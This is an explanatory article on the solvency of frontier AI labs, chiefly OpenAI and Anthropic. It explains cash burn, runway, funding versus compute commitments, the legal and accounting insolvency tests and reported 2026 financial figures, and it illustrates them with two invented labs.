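# Solvency analysis of frontier AI labs: cash, burn, funding and compute obligations

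## What solvency means for an AI company that spends more than it earns

Solvency is a company's ability to pay its debts and contractual bills as they fall due. It is a current concern for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have spent more than they earned for most of their existence, and outside investors have covered the difference. Both have also signed multi-year contracts for computing power. A solvency analysis estimates how long a lab can keep paying its bills, based on how much money it has, how fast it is using that money up, and what it has already agreed to buy.

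A company fails when it cannot pay a bill that is due. A lab with a huge loss may therefore be safe for years if its bank balance is even larger, and a lab can miss payroll even if its sales triple every year.

### What a lab pays for

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning time on large clusters of specialised chips, which labs mostly rent from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only part of it trains the models that labs release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to final training runs, the long computations that produce a named model. For OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training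 data and models that were never released. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three despite their very different budgets.

Running finished models for customers, known as inference, takes another slice of the compute, and staff take much of what remains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, put Anthropic's 2025 spending at roughly 42% research compute, 28% inference and 30% staff and everything else, working from press reports of the company's finances. The mix varies a good deal. Z.ai spent 59% on research compute and only 3% on inference in the first half of 2025. Anthropic has since moved further towards research: in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on research computing and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's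 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the US public.)

A lab could in theory cut its research spending immediately, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no lab can do so for long, because a lab that only serves its current models falls behind and loses its customers. He also gave a hypothetical example of a lab losing money even though its model is profitable. The model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the lab also spends $10 billion that year training the successor, so it loses $7 billion for the year.

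### Why the bills come before the customers

Data centres can take several years to set up, as Amodei noted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), so a lab that wants capacity in 2028 has to reserve it well before it knows what customers will want that year. Many of these contracts are non-cancellable or take-or-pay, so the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Customers don't commit to spending in the same way. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn points out that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

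Amodei explained to Patel that a lab's profit depends on how accurately it forecasts demand. Suppose a lab contracts for $100 billion of compute a year, planning to use half for customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for research. If the forecast is right, the lab makes $50 billion. If demand is only half the forecast, revenue is $75 billion, the compute bill is still $100 billion, and the lab loses $25 billion. The lab uses the idle chips for research, so it may well end up with a better model, but it still has to fund the loss.

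Amodei described an extreme case. A lab whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year could project that it would reach $1 trillion and buy $1 trillion of compute a year to match. If revenue then came in at $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the lab from bankruptcy. He left out the chance that suppliers would renegotiate or investors would step in, and he was defending his own company's more cautious purchases against those of rivals. Still, his arithmetic is right for a lab with no cash reserve and no willing lender.

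### The three financial statements

The income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year, and subtracts costs from revenue to reach the net profit or loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) lists the cost of researching new products among operating expenses, so a lab deducts its research spending straight away, even if the resulting model will sell for another two years. Some deductions are non-cash charges, which lower the reported profit without any money leaving the company. Paying staff in shares is one. Another arises when a company has borrowed through notes that convert into its own shares. If the shares rise in value, the company may have to record a loss. That is how Anthropic could report a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 while its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion, as Mowshowitz explains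 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

The cash flow statement covers the same period but counts only money that moved. It separates operating activities (receipts from customers, payments for cloud capacity, salaries), investing activities (including purchases of equipment and buildings) and financing activities (money raised from shareholders and lenders, or paid back to them). A lab that spends $10 billion more than it takes in and sells $15 billion of new shares will report a $5 billion increase in cash, so the total can look best in the year of the heaviest spending. Analysts therefore usually prefer free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings, because it excludes new funding.

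The balance sheet describes a company's finances on a single day. It lists the company's assets, which are the things of value it owns; its liabilities, which are what it owes; and shareholders' equity, which is what would remain for the owners after paying the liabilities. The assets include cash on hand, meaning the cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments that the company can spend freely at that date. The balance sheet is less useful for judging future bills. Under US accounting rules, a contract to buy cloud services in 2029 generally stays off it until the provider delivers the service, so investors have to look for such contracts in the footnotes.

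### Two legal tests

American law has two ways of deciding whether a company is insolvent, and a lab can pass one while failing the other.

Under the payment test, a company is insolvent if it does not pay its bills as they fall due. Creditors use this test to force a company into bankruptcy under section 303 of the Bankruptcy Code. If the company contests the case, the judge can rule for the creditors only if the company is "generally not paying such debtor's debts as such debts become due", leaving aside debts in genuine dispute, or if a custodian has recently taken charge of its property. The Senate's notes to the section, reprinted in govinfo's *Involuntary cases*, call this the equity insolvency test and trace it back hundreds of years in the courts of equity. Until Congress dropped the requirement in 1978, creditors had to prove an "act of bankruptcy", which often meant showing that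 the company's debts exceeded its assets.

Under the balance-sheet test in section 101(32) of the Code (govinfo), a corporation is insolvent when its debts are greater than all of its property "at a fair valuation". Judges use this definition to decide whether other creditors can recover payments a company made before it went bankrupt. Section 3302 of title 28 (govinfo (2023)), part of a 1990 statute on debts owed to the US government, combines both tests. It defines insolvency by the balance sheet, but a debtor who generally does not pay debts on time is presumed insolvent until someone proves otherwise.

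The balance-sheet test is a poor guide to an AI lab's solvency. The American Bankruptcy Institute article *Determining Insolvency in Preference and Fraudulent Conveyance Actions* notes that the Code does not define "fair valuation" and leaves the matter to case law. That is manageable for a company that owns warehouses and trucks, but a lab's main assets are its models and its staff. The accounts give the models little or no value because the lab has already deducted the cost of making them as research, and the price a buyer would pay for them can drop within months when a rival releases something better. The staff are not property, and they can resign. The reported liabilities are also misleading. Convertible notes can grow as investors become more optimistic, which makes the balance sheet look worse, while the cloud contracts that might bankrupt the company barely appear.

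A lab's valuation depends mostly on what investors think of its future, and a lab that needs new money every year or two depends on those same investors to pay its bills. If they lose confidence, the lab loses its valuation and its funding at the same time. Even a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars therefore offers creditors little protection when the lab can no longer raise money, which is when they would need it.

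The payment test in Section 303 is also limited, because it concerns bills the company is already failing to pay, while an investor or customer wants to know whether it can pay next year's.

### The accountants' one-year test

US accounting rules look one year ahead. In August 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes those rules, issued Accounting Standards Update 2014-15, usually called the going-concern standard (a going concern is a business that will carry on operating). For every annual and interim report, managers must evaluate whether the company is likely to be unable to meet its obligations as they become due within one year after it issues the statements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If so, there is "substantial doubt" about the company's survival, and managers must assess the conditions behind it and make disclosures. The standard covers both public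 and non-public companies (WilmerHale, *FASB Issues New Going Concern Standard*) and took effect for annual periods ending after 15 December 2016 (Mosco and Crowley, *FASB issues ASU on going concern*). Before that, US accounting rules gave managers no set guidance, and the assessment was only an audit procedure (Aprio, *What are the New “Going Concern” Disclosures?*, 2017).

The year now runs from the day the company issues its statements, or has them available to issue, rather than from the balance sheet date, as under the older practice. A lab that closes its books on 31 December 2026 and publishes them on 31 March 2027 has to consider its bills up to 31 March 2028.

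This assessment gives useful warning of a lab's problems, but only over a short period. Managers who expect to run out of money in month fourteen do not have to report substantial doubt, even if a compute contract runs for another four years. Outsiders may also never see the assessment, because private companies seldom publish their accounts. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI's audited 2025 statement became public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting.

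### Two opposite meanings of "commitment"

News reports about AI labs often mention commitments worth tens of billions of dollars, using the word for both money coming in and money going out. A funding commitment is money that investors or lenders have promised the lab. A compute obligation is money the lab has contracted to pay for cloud capacity, chips or data centres.

A single deal can involve both a large funding commitment and a long-term payment obligation. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use, and Anthropic committed to lease those chips for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The money goes to a separate company, not to Anthropic, and that company buys the chips, owns them and collects the rent.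 Anthropic gets computing power without paying for it up front, but the deal reduces its cash over five years rather than adding $34.5 billion to it.

Some commitments are also more binding than others. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $4 billion, and SpaceX could withdraw the capacity. Funding commitments can depend on conditions that the lab may not meet, and the lab cannot spend the money until it arrives.

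### Burn, runway and two invented labs

Cash burn is the net cash that a company uses in a period, normally its negative free cash flow. Runway is how long the cash on hand lasts under stated assumptions about receipts and payments. If the burn is steady, the formula is a single division:

runway in months = cash on hand ÷ monthly cash burn

If the burn changes, the analyst has to go month by month, adding receipts to the opening cash and subtracting payments, until the balance falls below zero.

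Alder and Birch are two imaginary labs. For simplicity, their customers pay at once, and neither lab buys equipment or has non-cash charges, so each lab's yearly loss equals its yearly burn.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, per year | $10bn | $10bn |
| Cost of serving customers | $4bn | $4bn |
| Research compute | $8bn | $8bn |
| Staff and everything else | $4bn | $4bn |
| Loss and cash burn, per year | $6bn | $6bn |
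| Cash on hand | $24bn | $2.5bn |
| Runway | 4 years | 5 months |

A news story about revenue and losses would read the same for both companies. Both pay their bills today, so both pass the payment test. Birch may even pass the balance-sheet test comfortably, if a larger company would pay $60 billion for its models and team. But without new money, Birch will be unable to pay its bills in the sixth month, and its managers would have to consider a going-concern warning in their next accounts.

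Birch could try to close its $6 billion gap by increasing revenue. Each extra dollar of revenue costs 40 cents to serve and leaves 60 cents, so Birch would need another $10 billion. It would have to double its sales within five months without spending more on research. Growth is more likely to help indirectly, by attracting investment. An investment of $12 billion, for example, would extend Birch's runway to 29 months, but only once Birch has received the money.

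Alder is less safe than the table suggests if it has signed a take-or-pay contract that adds $6 billion a year to its costs from the start of the second year. If revenue stays flat, Alder burns $6 billion in the first year and $12 billion a year after that. Its $24 billion then lasts two and a half years instead of four, even though its current cash, revenue and loss are the same with or without the contract.

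## Counting the cash held and the capital promised

The Alder and Birch examples gave each lab's cash balance. For a real lab, the analyst has to take the figure from a filing, a leak or a news story. Two stories about the same company can differ by billions without either being wrong, usually because they include different holdings or use balances from different days.

### What belongs in the count

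Cash on hand is the sum of cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments. Cash is money in bank accounts. Cash equivalents are very safe investments, such as Treasury bills, that mature within three months of purchase. Short-term investments are mostly bills and bonds that the company expects to turn into cash within a year.

Companies with more cash than they need for the coming year often buy bonds that mature in two or three years, which accountants list separately as long-term investments. A lab can sell some of these, such as two-year Treasury notes, in a day, though it may take a small loss if interest rates have risen. But long-term investments can also include assets that take months to sell, such as a stake in a private company, so it is safer to leave them out until the notes to the accounts show what they are. Press reports often use the looser phrase "cash and marketable securities",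 which can cover bonds of any maturity.

A company owns its restricted cash but cannot spend it freely, for example because it has pledged the money as a deposit on a data centre lease. American companies have to include restricted cash in the closing total on the cash flow statement, so that total may overstate what the lab can spend, and the balance sheet is a better source.

Undrawn credit is money that a bank has agreed to lend and the company has not yet borrowed. It adds to liquidity, but it isn't cash on hand. Lenders attach conditions to these agreements, and a lab whose finances get worse may no longer meet them, so it can lose the credit line when it most needs the money.

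The balance also needs a date, because a single funding round can now change it greatly within weeks. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026, and a balance taken just before that round would have been roughly half as large as one taken just after.

### Anthropic: $122 billion or $131 billion

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The next day, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the company's "cash and short-term investments" at $122 billion. A day later, Mowshowitz wrote, based on the same filing, that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

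Both balances probably date from 30 June, because the prospectus contained full accounts only for the first half of the year. As Mowshowitz points out, 26 days was too little time to prepare third-quarter statements to the standard that an S-1 requires. Even a later date for the larger balance would not explain much of the $9 billion gap, because Anthropic's third-quarter cash flow was positive by $2.6 billion, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

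Tully's label matches the definition of cash on hand almost word for word. Mowshowitz gives no breakdown, but his total most likely adds long-term investments, and perhaps some restricted cash. If so, $122 billion is the right starting point for estimating how long Anthropic could pay its bills, while $131 billion is the better measure of how much of its investors' money it still has, because a three-year bond is money the company has not spent.

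The $9 billion gap is small compared with either total, though it equals about seven months of payments under Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. It would matter far more at a lab with $15 billion.

### OpenAI: more than $100 billion, from unnamed sources

OpenAI's balances reach the public only through leaks, and these vary in quality.

The best evidence on OpenAI's cash is for the end of 2025. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on audited statements that Zitron obtained, reports just over $50 billion in total assets. Almost half of that, a little under $25 billion, was cash. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* gives $40 billion for the same date, citing documents that OpenAI shared with investors. The PYMNTS figure includes marketable securities as well as cash, so the two figures are compatible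 if OpenAI held around $15 billion in securities, more than a third of the $40 billion.

OpenAI's cash and marketable securities had risen to $73 billion by the end of March 2026, according to PYMNTS. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO* attributes the increase to the large funding round OpenAI announced late that month.

The most recent figure, more than $100 billion at the end of September, is less well supported. It appears to come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), a 1 December article that relied on people familiar with the company's finances. 杨 includes the balance in a summary of that article. A wire story on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, 东方财富网's *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (2026), attributes it only to "people familiar". Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI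 Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, repeats the number without a date, which makes it look like a current balance.

These repetitions don't confirm the figure, since they probably all come from the same few unnamed people. The figure is also a minimum of $100 billion, with no breakdown. It may cover only cash in the strict sense, in which case OpenAI's securities would be additional, or it may cover both cash and securities, which would make it comparable to the figure in the March documents. The cautious choice is to assume that it already includes the securities.

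Still, the claim is believable. It fits the earlier balances, which came from better sources, and the same leak included bad news about OpenAI's spending, so the leakers were not simply trying to flatter the company. An analyst can reasonably use $100 billion as the balance for 30 September, but not for December. At the average rate of cash burn OpenAI expects for 2026, it would have used about $8 billion between the two dates, and by then it was spending faster than that.

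### From announced funding to money received

Companies announce a funding round as a single number, which may combine money already in the bank with money that might never arrive. Suppose Birch, the imaginary lab with $2.5 billion in cash and a burn of $500 million a month, announces that a big cloud company will invest $12 billion. The contract divides the sum as follows.

| Part of the investment | Amount | Runway, counting this row and those above |
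|---|---|---|
| Cash at signing | $4bn | 13 months |
| Credits for the investor's own cloud service | $2bn | 17 months |
| Instalment payable when Birch releases its next model | $3bn | 23 months |
| Further amount, "up to" a limit, if the investor chooses | $3bn | 29 months |

Only $4 billion is cash on hand. The credits save Birch money only if it rents its computing from this investor. Birch partly controls whether the instalment is paid, but a lab that is running short of cash may have to delay the model that would release the money. An instalment that arrives in month 20 also cannot help a lab that ran out of cash in month 17. In the last row, the investor has promised nothing and has only an option, which it will use if Birch is doing well.

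A letter of intent is weaker still. It usually records that two companies plan to make a deal, and either can withdraw before they sign a final contract. In a solvency analysis, it is safest to count it as zero.

#### Instalments

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is a simple example of the difference between promised and paid capital. By 30 September 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment, leaving $1.4 billion still to come, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, which draws on Microsoft's disclosures. Listed investors often have to disclose such figures, so their quarterly reports can be a better source on a private lab's funding than the lab's press releases.

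OpenAI's reported balances give a rough estimate of when the money from its large round of early 2026 arrived. In the first quarter, cash and securities rose by $33 billion while OpenAI burned $3.7 billion, so about $37 billion came in from investors and lenders. From the end of March to the end of September, the balance rose by at least another $27 billion, although OpenAI was burning cash much faster. Its full-year forecast implies that it burned up to about $28 billion in those six months, if spending did not slow in the autumn. If the September balance was exactly $100 billion, OpenAI received between $27 billion and $55 billion after March.

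So a large part of the money came in months after the announcement. The arithmetic doesn't show how much came from new shares and how much from borrowing, or which investors paid. A common mistake is to add the whole announced round to the March balance, which counts the early payments twice because the $73 billion already included them.

Ehsan reports that OpenAI has secured $11 billion of a maximum of $20 billion in the unfinished round it began in the autumn. Here too, neither amount counts as cash on hand until investors have transferred the money.

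#### Convertible notes, credit and options

Amazon's support for Anthropic has come in three forms, which Cape Fear Advisors list from Amazon's report for the first quarter of 2026.

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic could spend the cash as soon as Amazon bought the notes, but until they convert, they are debt that it might have to repay. By early 2026 the notes were converting into non-voting preferred shares, which removes the need to repay them, so the full $8.0 billion counts as money received.

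Amazon also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic in stages, as computing capacity is delivered. It expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. Trading began on 19 November 2026, so the facility should run until about May 2029. More credit will tend to become available as Anthropic's bills to Amazon increase. The facility may cover some of those bills, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a general reserve for paying other suppliers. Once listed, Anthropic draws on the facility by issuing common stock to Amazon, which dilutes the other shareholders instead of adding debt.

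The remaining piece is Amazon's option to invest up to $5.0 billion more in future share sales, but Anthropic cannot demand the money. A test of whether Anthropic could survive a bad year should count none of it, because Amazon would be least likely to buy shares then.

#### Money from suppliers

Google has backed Anthropic with both cash and chips. It was one of seven companies that together paid about $26.0 billion in cash for Anthropic shares alongside the November listing. The leasing arrangement described earlier gave Anthropic the use of Google-designed chips but no cash. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the company that owns those chips had about $35 billion of debt, with $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chipmaker Broadcom.

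Suppliers who invest are also likely to get some of their money back through invoices. In the clearest case, about half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is about $17 billion in one year, more than the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest in total. OpenAI still received real money and used real computing power. But a press release about a supplier's investment describes only the money going to the lab, so the analyst has to find the contract to see what the lab pays the supplier.

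Some suppliers invest by giving labs computing power instead of cash. A lab can't use cloud credits to pay salaries or a rival cloud provider, so a lab that receives $2 billion in credits should record them as a reduction in future cloud bills, and only up to the amount it would otherwise have spent with that supplier before the credits expire.

### What Anthropic received from its listing

Reports of how much Anthropic raised in its stock market listing differ by tens of billions of dollars. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) gives $81 billion, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives more than $100 billion. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) published the number of shares in each part, all sold at $83, which is enough to explain both figures.

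| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offering, sold by Anthropic | 956.4m | $79.4bn | Anthropic |
| Main offering, sold by existing holders | 23.6m | $2.0bn | The holders |
| Extra shares bought by the underwriters | 147.0m | $12.2bn | Anthropic |
| Private placement with seven companies | 313.3m | $26.0bn | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440.3m | $119.5bn | $117.6bn to Anthropic |

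The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to the public, had an option to buy more if demand was strong, and they used all of it.

The right figure for Anthropic's bank balance is $117.6 billion, less the banks' fees and other expenses. Each percentage point of fees on the public offering would cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion. The $81 billion figure covers only the main offering, without the extra shares, and includes the $2 billion that went to existing holders. The "more than $100 billion" figure has to include the private placement, since the public offering came to only $93.5 billion even with the extra shares.

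Existing holders often sell some of their shares in a listing, and the company gets nothing from those sales. The holders' share was tiny here, but it can be a large part of the headline amount in other listings, and the cover page of the prospectus gives the split. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company planned to sell 801 million shares itself at between $70 and $78, which would have raised between $56 billion and $63 billion, excluding the underwriters' option and the private placement. By the time the sale closed, the main offering had grown by 155 million shares and the price had gone above the range. A balance estimate based on the last public draft of the prospectus would have been about $20 billion too low.

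Adding the $117.6 billion in November proceeds to the June balance of $122 billion in the prospectus gives about $240 billion before fees, and the third quarter's positive cash flow would add a little more. This is an estimate that leaves out Anthropic's other receipts and payments in October and November. But the company now has roughly twice the cash it reported in its prospectus, and it doesn't have to repay the new money because it sold shares.

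The placement money is as spendable as the rest, but it should be treated slightly differently because of who invested it. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, which all make chips or memory or rent out computing power. They gain if Anthropic buys more of what they sell, so they may be more willing than a pension fund to invest again if Anthropic gets into trouble. But if the trouble is a general fall in demand for AI, they may all be short of money at the same time as Anthropic.

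### Capital raised against cash left

Subtracting what a lab still holds from the capital it has raised since its founding shows how much it has used up over its whole life. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion left, a difference of only $10 billion. The wider balance is the right one here because Tully's $122 billion leaves out long-term investments. Using it would count those investments as spent and give $19 billion, nearly double.

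The $10 billion is net of about $3.45 billion in positive free cash flow that Tully calculates for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, so the company had probably used between $13 billion and $14 billion by the end of 2025. Dina's article cites a Financial Times comparison in which OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 alone, about $13.5 billion, was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. An operating loss can differ from the cash used, but the two results are of similar size, which makes the $10 billion easier to believe.

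The check overstates a lab's burn if the total for capital raised includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid, or if the lab spent some of its funding on buying back shares from employees. Customer prepayments make burn look lower, because they add to the cash balance before the lab has delivered the service. The check also leaves out computing equipment that somebody else has paid for. If Anthropic had borrowed $35 billion itself and bought the Google-designed chips, its cash use would look several times higher, even though it would be running the same machines.

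The result also depends on timing. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, and it forecasts an average of almost four times that per quarter for the rest of the year. A lifetime total from March would have shown little sign of this increase. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reasonably concluded from the March balance that OpenAI did not need new capital then, but by September the company was looking for another $30 billion.

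Anthropic's history is an even weaker guide to its future. It used about $10 billion to become one of the largest AI companies in the world, and by Mowshowitz's count it has now committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power.

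## Measuring how fast the cash is spent

A lab's cash balance is useful to an analyst only alongside its cash burn, the rate at which the lab uses up that cash. News stories usually report one of several kinds of loss instead. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. A net loss also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of the company's financial instruments. An adjusted operating loss leaves out costs that the company chooses to exclude, mainly pay in shares. With enough information, an analyst can calculate cash burn from any of these losses.

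### From net loss to cash burn

The first step is to turn the reported profit or loss into cash from operations:

cash from operations = net profit or loss + non-cash charges + money received early or paid late − money received late or paid early

Subtracting purchases of equipment and buildings then gives free cash flow, and the burn is the amount by which that is negative.

Birch, the imaginary lab, lost $6 billion a year when it and its customers paid every bill immediately. Now suppose it has convertible notes, pays staff partly in shares, owns some chips and reports a net loss of $20 billion.

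| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net loss | | −$20.0bn |
| Add back the rise in value of the convertible notes | +$12.0bn | −$8.0bn |
| Add back pay in shares | +$1.5bn | −$6.5bn |
| Add back depreciation | +$0.5bn | −$6.0bn |
| Add customers' payments for next year's service | +$1.0bn | −$5.0bn |
| Subtract Birch's advance payment to a cloud provider | −$1.5bn | −$6.5bn |
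| Add bills for this year that Birch will pay next year | +$1.0bn | −$5.5bn (cash from operations) |
| Subtract equipment purchases | −$2.5bn | −$8.0bn (free cash flow) |

Birch's burn is $8 billion, well under half its reported loss.

The largest correction is for the notes. Say Birch borrowed $1 billion through notes that convert into a fixed number of its shares, and those shares are now worth $13 billion. If Birch carries the notes at their current value, it records the $12 billion increase as a loss. If the notes convert, Birch issues the shares and no longer owes the debt; otherwise it normally owes the original $1 billion plus interest. If Birch's share price falls, it records a gain, so this part of its loss shrinks when the company is doing badly.

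Paying employees in shares dilutes existing shareholders' ownership but uses little cash, except for tax. When employees receive their shares, American companies often withhold some of them and pay the employees' tax in cash. Companies report that payment under financing activities, so free cash flow excludes it. The payment can be large for a newly listed company.

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years of its use. Birch paid for its existing chips in earlier years, so the $0.5 billion of depreciation is added back, while the $2.5 billion of new equipment counts in full when Birch pays for it. A lab that rents all its computers has almost nothing in either row. But if a lease amounts to buying the equipment in instalments, American accountants put most of each payment under financing, and free cash flow leaves that part out too.

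The prepayments and unpaid bills affect the timing of cash flows, and their effects tend to reverse. Next year, Birch has to serve its prepaid customers without receiving more money for that service, and pay this year's late bills. To understand Birch's underlying burn, an analyst should look at the total with and without these rows.

### Anthropic's $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80,748 million and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, according to company filings cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About 99% of the net loss came from below the operating line, and Tully attributes the vast bulk of it to the rising value of convertible notes.

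Cape Fear Advisors point out that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mostly on its preferred stock in Anthropic, and they describe the charge on Anthropic's statement as the mirror of that gain. They found a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, where roughly $40 billion of charges separated the operating loss from the net loss.

Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash and it spent $482 million on equipment and buildings, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion and no cash burn. This was a recent change. In 2025 the company had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion, and its computing and infrastructure bill alone was $7.3 billion, more than its revenue, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic三季度营收168亿美元，撑得起2万亿美元IPO吗？* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

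Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). The net loss for the quarter was $23,291 million. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $21,936 million of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Cash from operations for the first nine months was $6.6 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026).

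| Anthropic in 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7bn | −$23.3bn | −$104.0bn |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn | −$0.6bn | −$1.3bn |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6bn | +$2.5bn | +$4.1bn |
| Cash from operations | +$3.9bn | +$2.7bn | +$6.6bn |

The third-quarter cash figure is the nine-month total minus the first-half total. If Anthropic kept buying equipment at its first-half rate of about $240 million a quarter, its free cash flow for the nine months was close to $5.9 billion.

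The same distortion affects Anthropic's cumulative losses. By the end of September these had reached $156.2 billion, of which $135.1 billion came from revaluing the notes, 东方财富网 reports. The remaining $21 billion is about twice the $10 billion of investors' money that the company had used up. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted. The revaluation charges will stop once the notes formally convert, though the fourth-quarter accounts may include a final one.

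### How much of Anthropic's cash flow will last

In the first half, Anthropic's cash from operations was $4.6 billion better than its operating loss. Half of that difference, $2.3 billion, consists of costs that the company leaves out of its adjusted income: share-based pay, non-cash charitable donations and settlements (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Settlements do not really belong with the other two, since companies generally pay them in cash.

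The other $2.3 billion has to come from depreciation, interest and the timing of payments. Timing matters a great deal at a company growing this quickly. Anthropic's compute costs rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to about $9.9 billion in the third. If it paid for computing one month after using it, its unpaid bills would have grown from about $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion, adding $1.4 billion to cash from operations, or around half of the third quarter's total. That boost would end when compute costs stopped growing and reverse if they fell. Anthropic's payment terms may be quite different, but an analyst should check how much of a fast-growing lab's positive cash flow comes from bills it hasn't paid yet.

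The reasons for a loss also matter, because some expenses don't use cash. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed mainly $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Of these two items, only the computing uses cash. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

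Adjusted profit also needs care because no accounting rule specifies what a company may leave out. 字母榜 reported that Anthropic gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter at its investor day in October. Less than three weeks later, the filing gave 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The difference is roughly $600 million on $17 billion of revenue. Accounting rules define cash from operations, so companies have less room to adjust it, although management can still raise it by paying suppliers a few weeks later.

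Changes in the bank balance are not a reliable measure of burn either. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $122 billion in June to $131.9 billion in September, an increase of about $10 billion, while its operations brought in $2.7 billion. The other $7 billion must have come from new funding or from longer-term investments that it sold or reclassified. (The September balance is also close to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz gave in October, so his figure was probably a September balance and not a wider count of the June holdings. On that basis Anthropic had nearer $250 billion than $240 billion after its November listing, before fees.)

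Anthropic has spent very little on equipment because it rents nearly everything, but that is about to change. Tully reports that the company will in some cases buy the chips and other equipment for data centres that other firms operate, and that these make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. The cash will leave when Anthropic pays for the chips, but the income statement will spread the expense over several years. Its profits will then look better than its cash flow, the reverse of 2026. An investor used to ignoring Anthropic's losses because they were non-cash could wrongly treat its profits as cash.

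### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's quarterly results, like its cash balances, come from leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that put the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so the adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The margin improved, but the total loss, which matters more for paying suppliers, grew by $0.8 billion.

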